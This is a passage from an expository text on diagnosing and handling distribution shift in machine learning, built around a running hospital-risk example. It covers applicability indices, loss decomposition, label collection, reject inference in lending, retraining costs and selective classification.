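Locations with an index below a threshold form the model's *area of applicability*, where its cross-validation error should hold on average. To set the threshold, Meyer and Pebesma calculate the index for each training point, using only points from other cross-validation folds as possible neighbours, because the cross-validation error is measured on predictions made at those distances.

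They tested several thresholds on 972 simulated mapping tasks across Europe, with 25 to 100 sample sites each. The 95th percentile of the training values worked best. Inside the resulting area, the prediction error differed from the cross-validation error by 0.002 on average, while outside it the error was considerably higher. Their 2021 published version uses a different rule, the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the interquartile range, according to *waywiser* (2023), which describes software for assessing spatial models.

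The sites in these simulations were a random sample of the area the model had to map, so the tests contained few large gaps. Weighting by importance can also cause the index to miss unseen data. Suppose the risk of illness is flat up to age 64 and rises steeply afterwards. Age would have little importance in a model trained on the study, so differences in age would hardly affect the index, and a 70-year-old could fall inside the area of applicability. Fries and colleagues similarly warn that distances between inputs in their ecosystem data need not reflect the features that matter for prediction.

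A single nearby training case is also enough to make the index small. If the study had included three older patients, many of hospital B's patients over 64 might be close to one of them. The software described in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) therefore also counts the training points within the threshold distance, which helps distinguish thin coverage from good.

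Chemists who predict a molecule's behavior from its structure used the same idea earlier. They call the range of molecules for which a model is reliable its *domain of applicability*. Meyer and Pebesma mention a proposal from this field to measure distances in a neural network's internal representation. This adapts the distance to the task but doesn't work for models such as random forests.

#### One-class classifiers

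A *one-class classifier* learns a boundary around the training inputs without examples from outside it. Fang and colleagues use a one-class support vector machine to split a small labelled deployment sample into cases inside and outside the training support.

The boundary only approximates the support, because the user decides in advance roughly what share of training inputs may fall outside it and how closely it should follow the data. A loose boundary includes gaps in the training data, while a tight one excludes ordinary cases from thinly covered regions.

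#### Training-versus-deployment classifiers

The classifier that developers use to estimate importance weights can also help diagnose the shift, but its overall accuracy can be misleading. With samples of equal size and age band as the only feature, the best possible classifier is right 70% of the time for both hospital A and hospital B. It is right 80% of the time for the clinic that takes only patients aged 40 to 64, even though that clinic has no unseen region.

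The individual scores, each the probability that a patient came from the hospital rather than the study, are more useful. At hospital A, no patient scores above 2/3. At hospital B, the 30% of patients who are over 64 score 1. A cluster of deployment cases with scores close to 1 therefore suggests a gap in the training data. Training cases with scores close to 0 usually do no harm, because they are patients the hospital doesn't treat.

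Even these scores can't reliably distinguish an unseen region from a thinly covered one. If three of 10,000 training patients were over 64, the correct score for older patients would be 0.999, which no practical classifier can reliably distinguish from 1. Fries and colleagues instead use cutoffs when they compare outcomes between training and test data, dropping test cases with scores of 0.9 or more and training cases with scores of 0.1 or less. With training and test samples of equal size, a score of 0.9 corresponds to an importance weight of 9.

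This method can also detect a gap that doesn't matter. If the features include the date of the visit, the classifier can separate last year's patients from this year's perfectly, even if nothing relevant to the illness has changed. A classifier that is too simple can miss important gaps. If it adds up separate effects of age and smoking, for example, it may not detect that a particular combination of the two is missing.

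The table applies each check to three cases. In the last one, the study has three patients over 64 among ten thousand.

| Check | 70-year-old, none in the study | 60-year-old smoker, combination missing | 70-year-old, three in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range and category | Flagged | Missed | Missed if one of the three is older |
| Distance to nearest training case | Flagged if age counts enough | Flagged if smoking counts enough | Often missed |
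| One-class classifier | Usually flagged | Depends on the boundary | Usually flagged |
| Training-versus-deployment classifier | Flagged | Flagged if the classifier can represent combinations | Flagged |

#### From a flag to a loss of accuracy

A model may still classify a flagged case correctly. In *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, Bayram and Ahmed (2023) divided the inputs into regions by the ratio of deployment density to training density, then measured the performance of several classifiers in each. They used artificial data in which both distributions were normal, so every input had some training density. In some experiments they moved the centre of the data by three standard deviations, which makes the ratio about 90 at the new centre.

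With two features, random forests lost at most about 2% of their performance under the shifts. With four features, most losses exceeded 25%, and their size depended mainly on how complicated the true relation was. The density ratio shows where the model has little evidence, but not how hard the problem is there.

### Familiar cases under a new name

Researchers often skip these checks and call a test "out-of-distribution" because the test cases belong to a category missing from training. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, examined whether such tests really go beyond the training data. They trained models to predict properties of crystals, mainly the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements. In each of more than 700 tests, they left one group out of training, such as all materials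 containing iron or all crystals with a certain symmetry, and tested the models on that group.

Success was measured with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. On one large database, a neural network scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that removed a single element, and boosted trees, a much simpler method, did so in 68%. Results were better still in the tests that removed a symmetry class. The network scored above 0.95 every time that class was a space group, the most detailed kind.

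Li and colleagues examined where the test materials lay in the models' input space and found that most tests contained materials from regions that the training data covered well. For example, a slight distortion can move a cubic crystal into another symmetry class while barely changing its structure, so removing every cubic crystal from the training data still leaves many near-copies in it.

For the elements, the explanation is how the models represent them. Most of the models represented an element by properties such as its position in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons, which places a missing element between others in the training data. A language model that took text descriptions of the crystals as input, and so treated each element as a separate symbol, did worst in most of these tests despite good results on ordinary ones. Whether a material is unlike the training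 data can therefore depend on how the model represents it.

The models failed mainly on compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. The tests with poor results mostly used materials outside the region that the training data covered. In those tests, more training data or longer training improved the predictions little and sometimes made them worse, as we would expect in an unseen region. Averaging such tests with easier ones makes a model seem better at extrapolation than it is.

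Because of this mistake, a developer who sees good results on a test like the missing iron compounds may trust the model in a region that is truly unseen. Another may pay for new labels in a region that is unfamiliar only in name.

### Dividing up a loss of performance

All the checks so far use inputs alone, so they can't detect changes in $p(y|x)$ or measure how much error each problem adds. A labelled sample from deployment can do both, even if it is too small to train a new model. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) uses such a sample to split the increase in error into three parts.

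They can compare the old and new relations only for inputs that occur in both places. They therefore define a *shared distribution* that concentrates on inputs common to both:

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p_{tr}(x)\,p_{te}(x)}{p_{tr}(x)+p_{te}(x)}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still has to be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If either density is zero, so is $s(x)$. Write $L_{tr}(x)$ for the model's average loss at $x$ under the training relation and $L_{te}(x)$ for its average loss under the deployment relation. The increase in expected error is then

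$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s}[L_{tr}] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{tr}}[L_{tr}]}_{\text{harder but familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s}[L_{te} - L_{tr}]}_{\text{changed } p(y|x)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p_{te}}[L_{te}] - \mathbb{E}_{s}[L_{te}]}_{\text{rare or unseen inputs}}$$

To estimate the averages over $s$, Cai and colleagues again train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. When the samples are the same size, each training case is weighted by its probability of coming from deployment, and each deployment case by its probability of coming from training. These weights never exceed 1, so a few cases can't dominate the result through very large weights.

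In the hospital example, suppose the developers learn the outcomes of a sample of patients at each hospital and find that the model is wrong for 30% of those over 64. For hospital A, the shared distribution has 36% of patients under 40 and 64% aged 40 to 64. For hospital B, the shares are 40% and 60%, with nobody over 64.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in training | 9% | 9% |
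| Error on the shared distribution | 11.4% | 11.0% |
| Error at the hospital | 13% | 17.5% |
| Due to harder but familiar inputs | 2.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Due to changed $p(y \mid x)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Due to rare or unseen inputs | 1.6 points | 6.5 points |

The last term is above zero even at hospital A, where the study covers every patient. It includes any input that is more common in deployment than in the shared distribution, so a positive value doesn't prove that an unseen region exists. The developers also need to check which patients contribute to it.

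Cai and colleagues tested the method on American census data, using a model that predicts whether a person has a job. In one experiment, they trained the model only on people aged up to 25 and used it on the whole population. In another, the training data included all ages but too many young people. In a third, they trained the model on data from West Virginia, without education as an input, and used it to make predictions for Maryland.

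| Training data | Harder but familiar | Changed $p(y \mid x)$ | Rare or unseen | Remedy | Accuracy on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people up to 25 | 0.2 points | 0.0 | 17.2 | New data from all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Too many people up to 25 | 2.0 points | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweighting | 69% to 80% |
| West Virginia, no education | 0.8 points | 6.3 | 1.4 | Adding education | 61% to 70% |

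In the first experiment, the method correctly attributed almost all of the loss to rare or unseen inputs. Age was the most important feature in the classifier that separated the two samples, so the researchers knew what kind of data to collect.

The second experiment is harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues point to the larger first term as a sign that reweighting might be enough, and reweighting did work well. But the term for rare or unseen inputs was still more than twice as large, so a developer who acted only on the largest term would have collected new data unnecessarily. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the split between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary. The sizes of the terms are better for telling input changes from changes in $p(y|x)$ than for telling thin coverage from none. For the second distinction, developers also need the classifier's scores or knowledge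 of how the data were collected.

The method needs some shared inputs, so it won't work for the geriatric ward that admits nobody under 65. A small labelled sample also limits its precision. If hospital B's developers learned the outcomes of 200 patients, only about 60 would be over 64, and the estimated error of 30% for that group would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

Cai and colleagues also used the method to test the domain-invariant representations described earlier. They compared an ordinary network with one trained to represent old and new satellite images similarly. This training mostly replaced one kind of accuracy loss with another. The second network lost 1.7 points in total to changes in the inputs, compared with 7.4 for the ordinary network, but it lost 5.3 points to a changed relation between representation and label, compared with about zero.

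### How often the relation itself changes

Evidence from real data suggests that developers shouldn't take covariate shift for granted, even though it is convenient to assume because they can study it without labels. Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, found that concept shift is common in tabular data, which is data in rows and columns, such as hospital records.

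Fries and colleagues tested whether the relation between inputs and outputs had changed in ecosystem measurements. They trained a model on the training sites and compared its error on held-out training data and on test data, after reweighting the test inputs to match the training inputs where the two overlapped. If the relation had stayed the same, the two errors would have been similar. The error on the test data was higher in all three of their tests, which indicates that the relation had changed.

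The amount of concept shift didn't follow the amount of covariate shift. The inputs changed least in the test on later years, yet their relation to water loss changed more there than at the random new sites. A developer who had checked only the inputs would have considered the later years the safest case.

Some of this concept shift comes from missing features, such as soil properties. In the West Virginia experiment, Cai and colleagues created such a shift on purpose by leaving out education. People in Maryland have more education on average, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded features were more likely to have a job in one state than in the other. Adding education to the model removed most of the problem without a new training set from Maryland.

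A developer who finds concept shift should therefore first look for an unrecorded variable that differs between the two places. Concept shift can be detected only where the two sets of inputs overlap. Even thousands of outcomes from hospital B's patients over 64 couldn't show whether the relation had changed, because the study has no patients of that age to compare them with.

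## Collecting labels in the unseen region and retraining

Outcomes from hospital B's patients over 64 would show how often the model is wrong about them. Without those outcomes, the developers know only that the model's overall error at the hospital lies between 8.5% and 38.5%.

### What 200 labels settle

Suppose the developers choose 200 of the hospital's patients aged 65 or over at random, find out which of them fell ill, and discover that the model was wrong about 60, or 30%. The overall error is then

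$$8.5\% + 0.30 \times 30\% = 17.5\%$$

With 200 patients, the 30% error rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/200}$, or 3.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 6.4 points. Older patients make up 30% of the hospital's patients, so the margin on the overall error is 0.30 × 6.4, or about 2 points. This treats the 8.5% as exact. If it comes from the 1,000 test patients used earlier, the overall margin is about 2.6 points.

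On its own, a sample of 200 patients from the whole hospital would give a margin of 5.3 points, because most of the labels would go to younger patients, whose error rate the developers can already estimate. Labelling some younger patients is still worthwhile, since the 8.5% assumes that features relate to illness in the same way at the hospital as in the study.

The developers must choose the older patients at random. If they use only those who came back to the hospital with symptoms, selection depends on the label again. They may also have to wait for the labels. If the model predicts illness within five years, labeling new patients takes five years of follow-up, unless the hospital has old records with the same features and known outcomes.

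To reduce the error, the developers have to train the model on older patients, and 200 may be too few to learn how a large number of features relate to illness at that age. They also can't fairly test the new model on the patients used to train it. If they set aside 50 of the 200 for testing, the margin of error on a 30% error rate among older patients grows from 6 percentage points to 13. Cross-validation uses the 200 patients more efficiently.

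### Training on old and new labels together

Fang and colleagues propose a way to combine the two sources, which they call *generalised importance weighting*. Ordinary weighting leaves out the error in the unseen region, so they add a term for it. As before, $U$ is the unseen region and $u$ its share of deployment cases. The expected error is

$$R(f) = (1-u)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{tr}}\left[\tilde w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\right] + u\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{te}}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\,|\,x \in U\right]$$

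The weights $\tilde w(x)$ make the training data match the covered part of deployment, and they average 1. Old data estimate the first term and new labels estimate the second. The method starts from a large training set and a small labelled sample from deployment:

1. Train a network briefly on the training data and use the output of one of its hidden layers to represent each input.
2. Fit a one-class support vector machine to the representations of the training inputs.
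3. Use it to split the deployment sample into covered and unseen cases. The unseen share estimates $u$.
4. Weight the training data to match the covered cases.
5. Add the unseen cases to the training data directly, without importance weights, and minimise the two terms together.

For the fourth step, Fang and colleagues recalculate the weights throughout training by matching the losses in small batches of old and new cases.

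At hospital B, the recruitment rule already provides the split, and $u$ is 30% according to the hospital's unlabelled records. The developers can therefore use all 200 labels for older patients. With 1,000 study patients, each older patient counts for 0.30/200 = 0.0015 of the total and each study patient aged 40 to 64 for 1.25/1,000 = 0.00125. With 10,000 study patients, an older patient would count 12 times as much as one aged 40 to 64, so chance features of those 200 people could strongly affect the model.

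The paper's formula for the expected objective counts the covered share twice, because it multiplies the first term by that share and also uses the ratio $p_{te}/p_{tr}$, which already includes it. Implemented as written, the formula would give hospital B's younger patients a total weight of 0.49 instead of 0.70. The older patients would keep their 0.30, so the younger patients' share of the total weight would fall from 70% to 62%. The algorithm avoids this by calculating the weights from the covered cases alone.

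#### Results

In the earlier task with four coloured squares, reweighting failed on the checkerboard because all the training points were on the left. The generalised method used the same four labelled deployment points but trained on the two from the right, and it did well on both patterns. The researchers placed those two points at the centres of their squares, which made the task somewhat easier than random placement would have.

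They then tested the method on images, with two labelled deployment examples per digit or ten per kind of object. In the object task, the model sorts photographs into 20 broad categories, and the training data include only two of the five kinds of object in each category. The table gives accuracy in deployment:

| Training data | Deployment data | New labels only | Old data, then new labels | Reweighting | Generalised weighting |
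|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 3 | Digits 0 to 9 | 79% | 88% | 81% | 95% |
| Digits 0 to 3 | Digits 2 to 9 | 80% | 86% | 75% | 91% |
| Red digits | Red, green and blue digits | 31% | 80% | 40% | 94% |
| 2 of 5 kinds per category | All 5 kinds | 29% | 43% | 56% | 60% |

Reweighting used the same new labels only to set the weights. On the coloured digits, it reached 40% accuracy, little better than a model would score by getting the red third right and guessing the rest. The gain on photographs was much smaller, and a method that trains the network to give cases with the same label similar representations, regardless of source, did slightly better, at 61%.

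Generalised weighting had a larger advantage over that method when the training data had other faults too. After the researchers made half of the digit classes a hundred times rarer in training, generalised weighting was 92% accurate on digits 0 to 9, compared with 73% for the competing method.

Putting unseen cases in the covered group reduces accuracy more than the reverse error, so treating a doubtful case as unseen is usually safer. With 20% of the training labels wrong, accuracy on the digits was 94.6%. Moving 70% of the unseen cases into the covered group reduced it to 86.8%, while moving 70% of the covered cases into the unseen group reduced it only to 93.6%.

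The digits are an easy test because each image has one correct label, so two examples of a new digit can teach the model a lot, while two older patients would teach it almost nothing about the risk of illness. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a labelled sample that follows the deployment distribution exactly and isn't very small. They also acknowledge that using the same few cases for training and validation can make the results in the unseen region look too good.

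### How much a new label is worth

A developer with a large study and a limited budget needs to know how many new labels the old ones can replace. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, answer this for covariate shift with a number $\gamma$, which they call the *transfer exponent*. It measures how quickly training data become scarce near a typical deployment case.

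Let $B(x,r)$ be the set of inputs within distance $r$ of $x$, with distances scaled so that the largest is 1. The exponent is the smallest $\gamma$ for which some constant $C > 0$ satisfies

$$p_{tr}(B(x,r)) \ge C\,r^{\gamma}\,p_{te}(B(x,r))$$

for every $r$ and essentially every deployment input $x$. If no importance weight exceeds some limit, as at hospital A, then $\gamma = 0$. If deployment cases are spread evenly but the training density falls towards zero at some point $x_0$ like $|x-x_0|^{\gamma}$, the exponent is that power. An unseen region makes it infinite, because a small enough neighbourhood of a 75-year-old contains no study patients at all.

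The exponent $\gamma$ depends on the direction of the shift. It is 0 when a model is trained on the study's patients and used at the clinic for ages 40 to 64. It would be infinite if the model were trained on the clinic's patients and used on the study's population.

Kpotufe and Martinet then found how fast the *excess error* can fall, which is the amount by which a classifier's error exceeds that of the best possible one. Suppose the outcome rate changes with the features at a limited slope and deployment cases are spread fairly evenly over $d$ features. With $n_{tr}$ old labels and $n_{te}$ new ones, the worst-case excess error falls like a power of

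$$n_{tr}^{\,(2+d)/(2+d+\gamma)} + n_{te}$$

The first term is roughly the number of deployment labels that the old labels can replace, ignoring constant factors. For one feature and 10,000 old labels:

| Transfer exponent $\gamma$ | Approximate worth in deployment labels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 100 |
| Infinite | 1 |

A few hundred new labels hardly improve the model when $\gamma$ is zero, but they can matter more than the whole study when $\gamma$ is 3. The result holds even for a method that knows both input distributions exactly, so collecting more unlabelled records from the hospital can't improve the rate.

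The last row of the table makes hospital B's situation look worse than it is, because the exponent describes the least covered part of deployment, however small that part is. The study is still valuable for the 70% of patients who are under 65. But the theorem implies that adding more study patients can't keep reducing the overall error towards its minimum, because the mistakes on the 30% who are 65 or older remain until new labels reduce them.

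The exponent can be infinite even without an unseen region. Two normal distributions whose centres are far enough apart have an infinite exponent, even though both have positive density at every input. Very thin coverage can be as bad as none by this measure.

### Choosing which cases to label

Developers who use *active learning* let an algorithm choose which cases people should label. A common approach is to request labels where the model is least certain, but many models are confidently wrong far from their training data. Kpotufe and Martinet instead extend a rule by Berlind and Urner that depends only on where the labelled cases lie:

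1. Pool the labelled training inputs with the unlabelled deployment inputs.
2. For each deployment case, find its $2k$ nearest neighbours in the pool, counting the case itself.
3. If at least $k$ of them are already labelled or chosen for labelling, skip the case. Otherwise, add it to the cases to label.

With $k = 5$ and age as the only feature, a 50-year-old at hospital B would usually have at least five study patients among the ten nearest neighbours, so the rule would skip that patient. The first 75-year-old considered would have none, so that patient would need a label. Later patients of about the same age could be covered by those already chosen, so not everyone over 64 would need a label.

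Kpotufe and Martinet apply the rule for many values of $k$ at once. They prove that the resulting classifier reaches nearly the best possible rate even when $\gamma$ is unknown, and that with high probability the procedure requests no labels if the old data are plentiful enough. Their guarantee assumes covariate shift, so the procedure could miss a change in the relation between features and labels in the covered region. The guarantee also depends on a distance that reflects the features that matter.

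Cases chosen in this way don't form a random sample, so the model's average error on them isn't a reliable estimate of its overall error at the hospital. One solution is to choose cases at random but with different, recorded probabilities. Suppose only 5% of the hospital's older patients are over 85. An ordinary random sample of 200 older patients would include about ten of them, too few to estimate the error for that group reliably. The developers could sample patients over 85 at five times the normal rate and give each a fifth of the usual weight when calculating the overall error. Reweighting works here because every older patient now has a known, non-zero chance of selection.

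### Lending: outcomes only for the people a model accepts

A hospital can usually look up what happened to a patient whom a study excluded, but a lender can't find out whether an applicant would have repaid a loan that it never made. Lenders estimate the chance of default with models called *scorecards*, and they see outcomes only for the applicants they accept. If a lender always rejects applicants whose estimated risk is above a cut-off, those applicants have no chance of selection and form an unseen region.

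*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that selection depends only on the recorded features if the lender strictly follows its scorecard. In practice, staff may overrule the scorecard because of something that isn't among those features, such as a court judgment for debt. The observed outcomes can then be misleading even for the kinds of applicant the lender accepts.

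#### Guessing the missing outcomes

*Reject inference* means estimating whether rejected applicants would have defaulted and using those estimates in training. The simplest version labels all of them as defaults. Another version labels them with a model trained on accepted applicants, so the labels are only that model's extrapolations. A third, called parcelling, groups rejected applicants by score and assumes that each group defaults more often than accepted applicants with the same scores, by an amount the analyst has to choose.

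Kozodoi and colleagues designed a more cautious version:

1. Discard the rejected applicants who least resemble accepted ones, because guesses about them are unreliable, and those who resemble them most, because they add little information.
2. Train a logistic regression on accepted applicants and use it to label only the remaining cases with the most extreme scores, adding more defaults than repayments.
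3. Train a stronger, tree-based model on the enlarged data.
4. Repeat the labelling and training until the estimated performance stops improving.

The method uses logistic regression to assign labels, partly because trees can't extrapolate beyond the values seen among accepted applicants. However, it discards the least familiar applicants, so it avoids the part of the unseen region where the lender knows least.

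*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) noted that there was little evidence of how well reject inference works, and that a decisive test needs real outcomes for both accepted and rejected applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues had such data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. The data included 39,579 accepted applications, 18,047 rejected ones, and another 1,967 that Monedo had approved at random. They concluded that reject inference has only modest potential to improve a scorecard.

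They found that correcting the evaluation had a larger benefit. Their method gives each rejected applicant a random outcome based on an earlier estimate of that person's risk, calculates the scorecard's performance on all applicants, and averages the result over many draws. Using it to choose the acceptance rate improved profit by about 8%. This method also relies on assumed outcomes, but for evaluation only their overall pattern has to be roughly right, whereas training depends on which individuals default.

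#### Accepting some applicants at random

Among the loans Monedo approved at random, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of its normal loans. If it had made the same 1,967 loans to applicants its scorecard accepted, we would expect about 770 bad loans instead of 1,300. Approving applicants at random therefore led to roughly 530 extra defaults. If Monedo lost €200 on each default, a figure invented for illustration, it would have lost about €106,000 more.

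Selection can't explain the whole difference between 39% and 66%. Even if every rejected applicant had defaulted, the rate among accepted and rejected applicants together would have been only 58%. The random sample must therefore differ from the other applications in some additional way, perhaps because it comes from another period.

A lender can reduce the cost by randomising approvals only among applicants it would normally reject, since those are the ones whose outcomes it lacks. If it approved a random 2% of the 18,047 rejected applicants, it would make about 360 loans and could estimate the default rate among rejected applicants to within about 5 percentage points. At €200 per default, it could lose at most €72,000, and interest from the loans that were repaid would offset some of the losses. Each loan would represent 50 rejected applicants, so the sample might still be too small to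 train a detailed model. The lender could approve more applicants whose estimated risk is just above the cut-off, where it might consider lending in future, and fewer whose estimated risk is very high.

Unlike reject inference, random approval also removes selection on the label if staff can't overrule the draw, because approval then doesn't depend on anything they know about the applicant. But it exposes some people to debts they can't repay, and the lender's own accounts may leave out that harm.

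### When retraining pays

New labels cost money, and so do training, checking and installing a new model. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat retraining as a choice that comes up again in every period. Let $c$ be the cost of retraining once, $e$ the cost of one mistake and $N$ the number of predictions per period. They combine these into a cost ratio:

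$$\alpha = \frac{c}{eN}$$

If the developers retrain $r$ times over $T$ periods and the model in use during period $t$ has error rate $E_t$, the total cost is

$$eN\left(\alpha r + \sum_{t=1}^{T} E_t\right)$$

Retraining once is worth the cost if it reduces the sum of the later error rates by more than $\alpha$. Suppose hospital B makes 1,000 predictions a month, each mistake costs €100, and collecting labels and retraining costs €60,000. Then $\alpha$ is 0.6. If retraining cuts the error among older patients from 30% to 20%, the overall error falls by 3 points, and the hospital recovers the cost after 0.6/0.03 = 20 months. Missing an illness usually costs more than a false alarm, so a real calculation would need a separate cost for each.

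$E_t$ is hard to estimate because it refers to the future performance of models that may not exist yet. Regol and colleagues forecast it with a simple regression, using past error rates, the dates of the training and test data, the time between them, and how far the average features have recently moved. The forecast gives a range of possible errors. Their method retrains if doing so would lower the 95th percentile of the total cost, which guards against bad outcomes instead of minimising the average cost.

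They tested it on seven datasets, each with eight periods in which to decide whether to retrain. Averaged over a range of cost ratios, it had the lowest cost on six datasets. An earlier cost-aware method, CARA, was slightly better on the seventh, flight delays. The table shows the results for predicting whether electricity prices would rise or fall. ADWIN retrains whenever it detects a shift, and the best schedule was chosen with knowledge of the future.

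| Method | Retrainings at $\alpha = 0.1$ | Accuracy | Cost | Retrainings at $\alpha = 0.9$ | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best schedule | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 | 0 | 66% | 2.68 |
| Regol and colleagues | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 |
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 | 1.0 | 70% | 3.27 |
| CARA | 0.3 | 66% | 2.73 | 0 | 65% | 2.78 |

ADWIN retrained equally often at both cost ratios because it doesn't account for cost. The forecasting method did change how often it retrained, but when the retraining cost was low, it still retrained less than half as often as the best schedule.

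Regol and colleagues also give an upper bound on the number of worthwhile retrainings, to help decide whether to consider retraining at all. The bound is $T - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$, where $L$ is the largest difference in error between two successive models on the same data. This can't be right when few periods remain. With one period left, it rules out retraining at any cost $\alpha$ above zero, even if retraining would save more than $\alpha$. Comparing the expected savings with $\alpha$ directly is safer.

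### Retraining on the same gap

The calculation assumes that labelled data arrive in every period and represent the cases the model has to handle. If the new labels never include the unseen region, no retraining schedule can repair the model there.

Suppose the study behind hospital B's model keeps recruiting under its old rule, and the developers retrain every year. Each year adds more patients under 65, but no labels to correct the mistakes on older patients, which account for 9 of the 17.5 points of error. An automatic rule for deciding when to retrain wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it would use an error estimate from the same labelled patients. With hospital B's mix of younger patients, that estimate would be about 12%.

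In lending, the model maintains the gap in the labels because the lender observes repayment only for applicants the model accepts. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that accepted applicants with its scorecard, observed whether they repaid, and retrained on everyone accepted so far. Over 500 rounds, with new applicants from the same population each time, the scorecard rejected everyone with values between −3 and 1 on one feature. The population was densest in that range, but the lender never collected labels there.

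A retraining schedule therefore needs a plan for collecting labels in every region where the model is used. Hospital B could follow up a random sample of patients of all ages each year, and the lender could keep approving a small share of the applicants it would otherwise reject.

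## What can be done without new labels

When new labels are unavailable or too expensive to collect, developers can restrict a model to cases its training data cover, let it abstain, or lower its confidence where evidence is missing. None of these options reveals the outcomes for cases the training data don't cover, and each has drawbacks.

### Narrowing the population

Hospital B could use the model only for patients under 65, for whom the weighted study data give an expected error of 12.1%. The other 30% of its patients would get no prediction.

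An age limit is simple because the developers know the recruitment rule. With many features, they need a numerical rule, and causal inference offers one. To estimate a treatment's effect from ordinary records, analysts compare people who received it with similar people who didn't. The *propensity score*, $e$, is the probability that a person with given features received the treatment. If $n$ people share the same score and their outcomes have variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes has a variance of about

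$$\frac{\sigma^2}{ne} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n(1-e)} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,e(1-e)}$$

This is $4\sigma^2/n$ at a score of 0.5, $11\sigma^2/n$ at 0.1 and $101\sigma^2/n$ at 0.01, so a few people with extreme scores can make the whole estimate imprecise.

Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects*, worked out which part of a sample gives the most precise estimate. Under some conditions, the choice depends only on the propensity score. For a wide range of distributions, *trimming* everyone whose estimated score is below 0.1 or above 0.9 comes close to the best choice.

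Trimming changes the question from how the treatment affects the whole population on average to how it affects, on average, people who had a reasonable chance both of receiving it and of going without it. If doctors almost never give a drug to people over 80, the trimmed estimate will reflect little of the drug's effect on that group. An earlier version of the paper has the apt title *Moving the Goalposts* (2006). Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) object that the people who remain may not represent the population that policymakers care about, and suggest that researchers may prefer to make additional assumptions, which here would mean extrapolating.

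For a predictive model, the probability that a case came from the training sample, $P(t=1|x)$, replaces the propensity score. Only the lower limit on this probability matters. When the training and deployment samples are the same size, that limit excludes deployment cases with an importance weight above 9.

This rule excludes hospital B's patients over 64 whether the study had none of them or three among ten thousand. With three, trimming raises the effective sample size from about 33 to about 7,100. However, doctors can't apply a limit on an estimated score as easily as an age limit, so the developers would still have to describe the excluded patients in plain terms.

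### Declining individual cases

A *selective classifier* either predicts a label or declines to answer. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved that such a classifier can have useful guarantees under any covariate shift, even when the training and deployment supports don't overlap. They call the approach *PQ learning*, after their symbols for the two distributions. It needs labelled training cases and unlabelled deployment cases. For a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$ and enough data, the classifier meets two conditions with high probability:

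- It gives wrong answers for at most a share $\epsilon$ of deployment cases.
- It declines at most a share $\epsilon$ of cases from the training distribution.

A classifier that declines everything makes no mistakes, and one that answers everything declines nobody, so the difficulty is in meeting both conditions together.

The guarantee assumes that the features fully determine the label through a rule from a known class. The class must also have a limited *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

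1. Train a classifier $h$ that fits the labelled training cases.
2. Search the class for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on every training case but disagrees on many of the deployment cases not yet declined.
3. Decline every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the deployment sample.

The true rule fits the training labels, so it is always a candidate in the second step. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the deployment sample, the search would find the true rule or another candidate that disagrees with $h$ even more, and the algorithm would continue. The algorithm never declines a training case, so it rarely declines new cases from the same source.

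Suppose, in the earlier geriatric ward example, that nobody under 65 in the study fell ill and that each rule in the class predicts illness from some cutoff age upwards. If $h$ predicts that nobody will fall ill, the rule with a cutoff of 65 agrees with $h$ on everyone in the study and disagrees on everyone on the ward, so the algorithm declines to answer for any ward patient. It meets both conditions because it makes no mistakes on the ward and still answers for everyone under 65.

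The guarantee survives disjoint supports because it sets no fixed limit on how many deployment cases the classifier may decline. Goldwasser and colleagues do give relative limits. The share declined in deployment is at most the share declined in training plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. A tighter limit applies to inputs whose importance weight is at most $\Lambda$:

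$$P_{te}\left(x \text{ declined and } w(x)\le\Lambda\right) \le \Lambda\,P_{tr}\left(x \text{ declined}\right)$$

With $\epsilon$ = 2%, the limits on the share of patients declined are:

| Site | Limit from total variation | Limit from weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 42% | 4% |
| Hospital B | 42% | 2.5% from those under 65, plus all 30% who are older |
| Geriatric ward | 100% | 100% |

Rejectron still classifies an unfamiliar case when every rule in the assumed class that fits the study data gives the same answer. If some 60-year-olds in the study had fallen ill, for example, every age cutoff that fits the data would predict illness at 70, so Rejectron would too.

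#### Why the method needs unlabelled deployment data

Every finite study has small gaps between its patients, and a classifier that made no prediction in any of these gaps would make none for almost everyone. Unlabelled deployment cases show which gaps contain many patients. Without them, even a single rare mistake can lead to many errors, because many deployment cases may be similar to the ones it affects.

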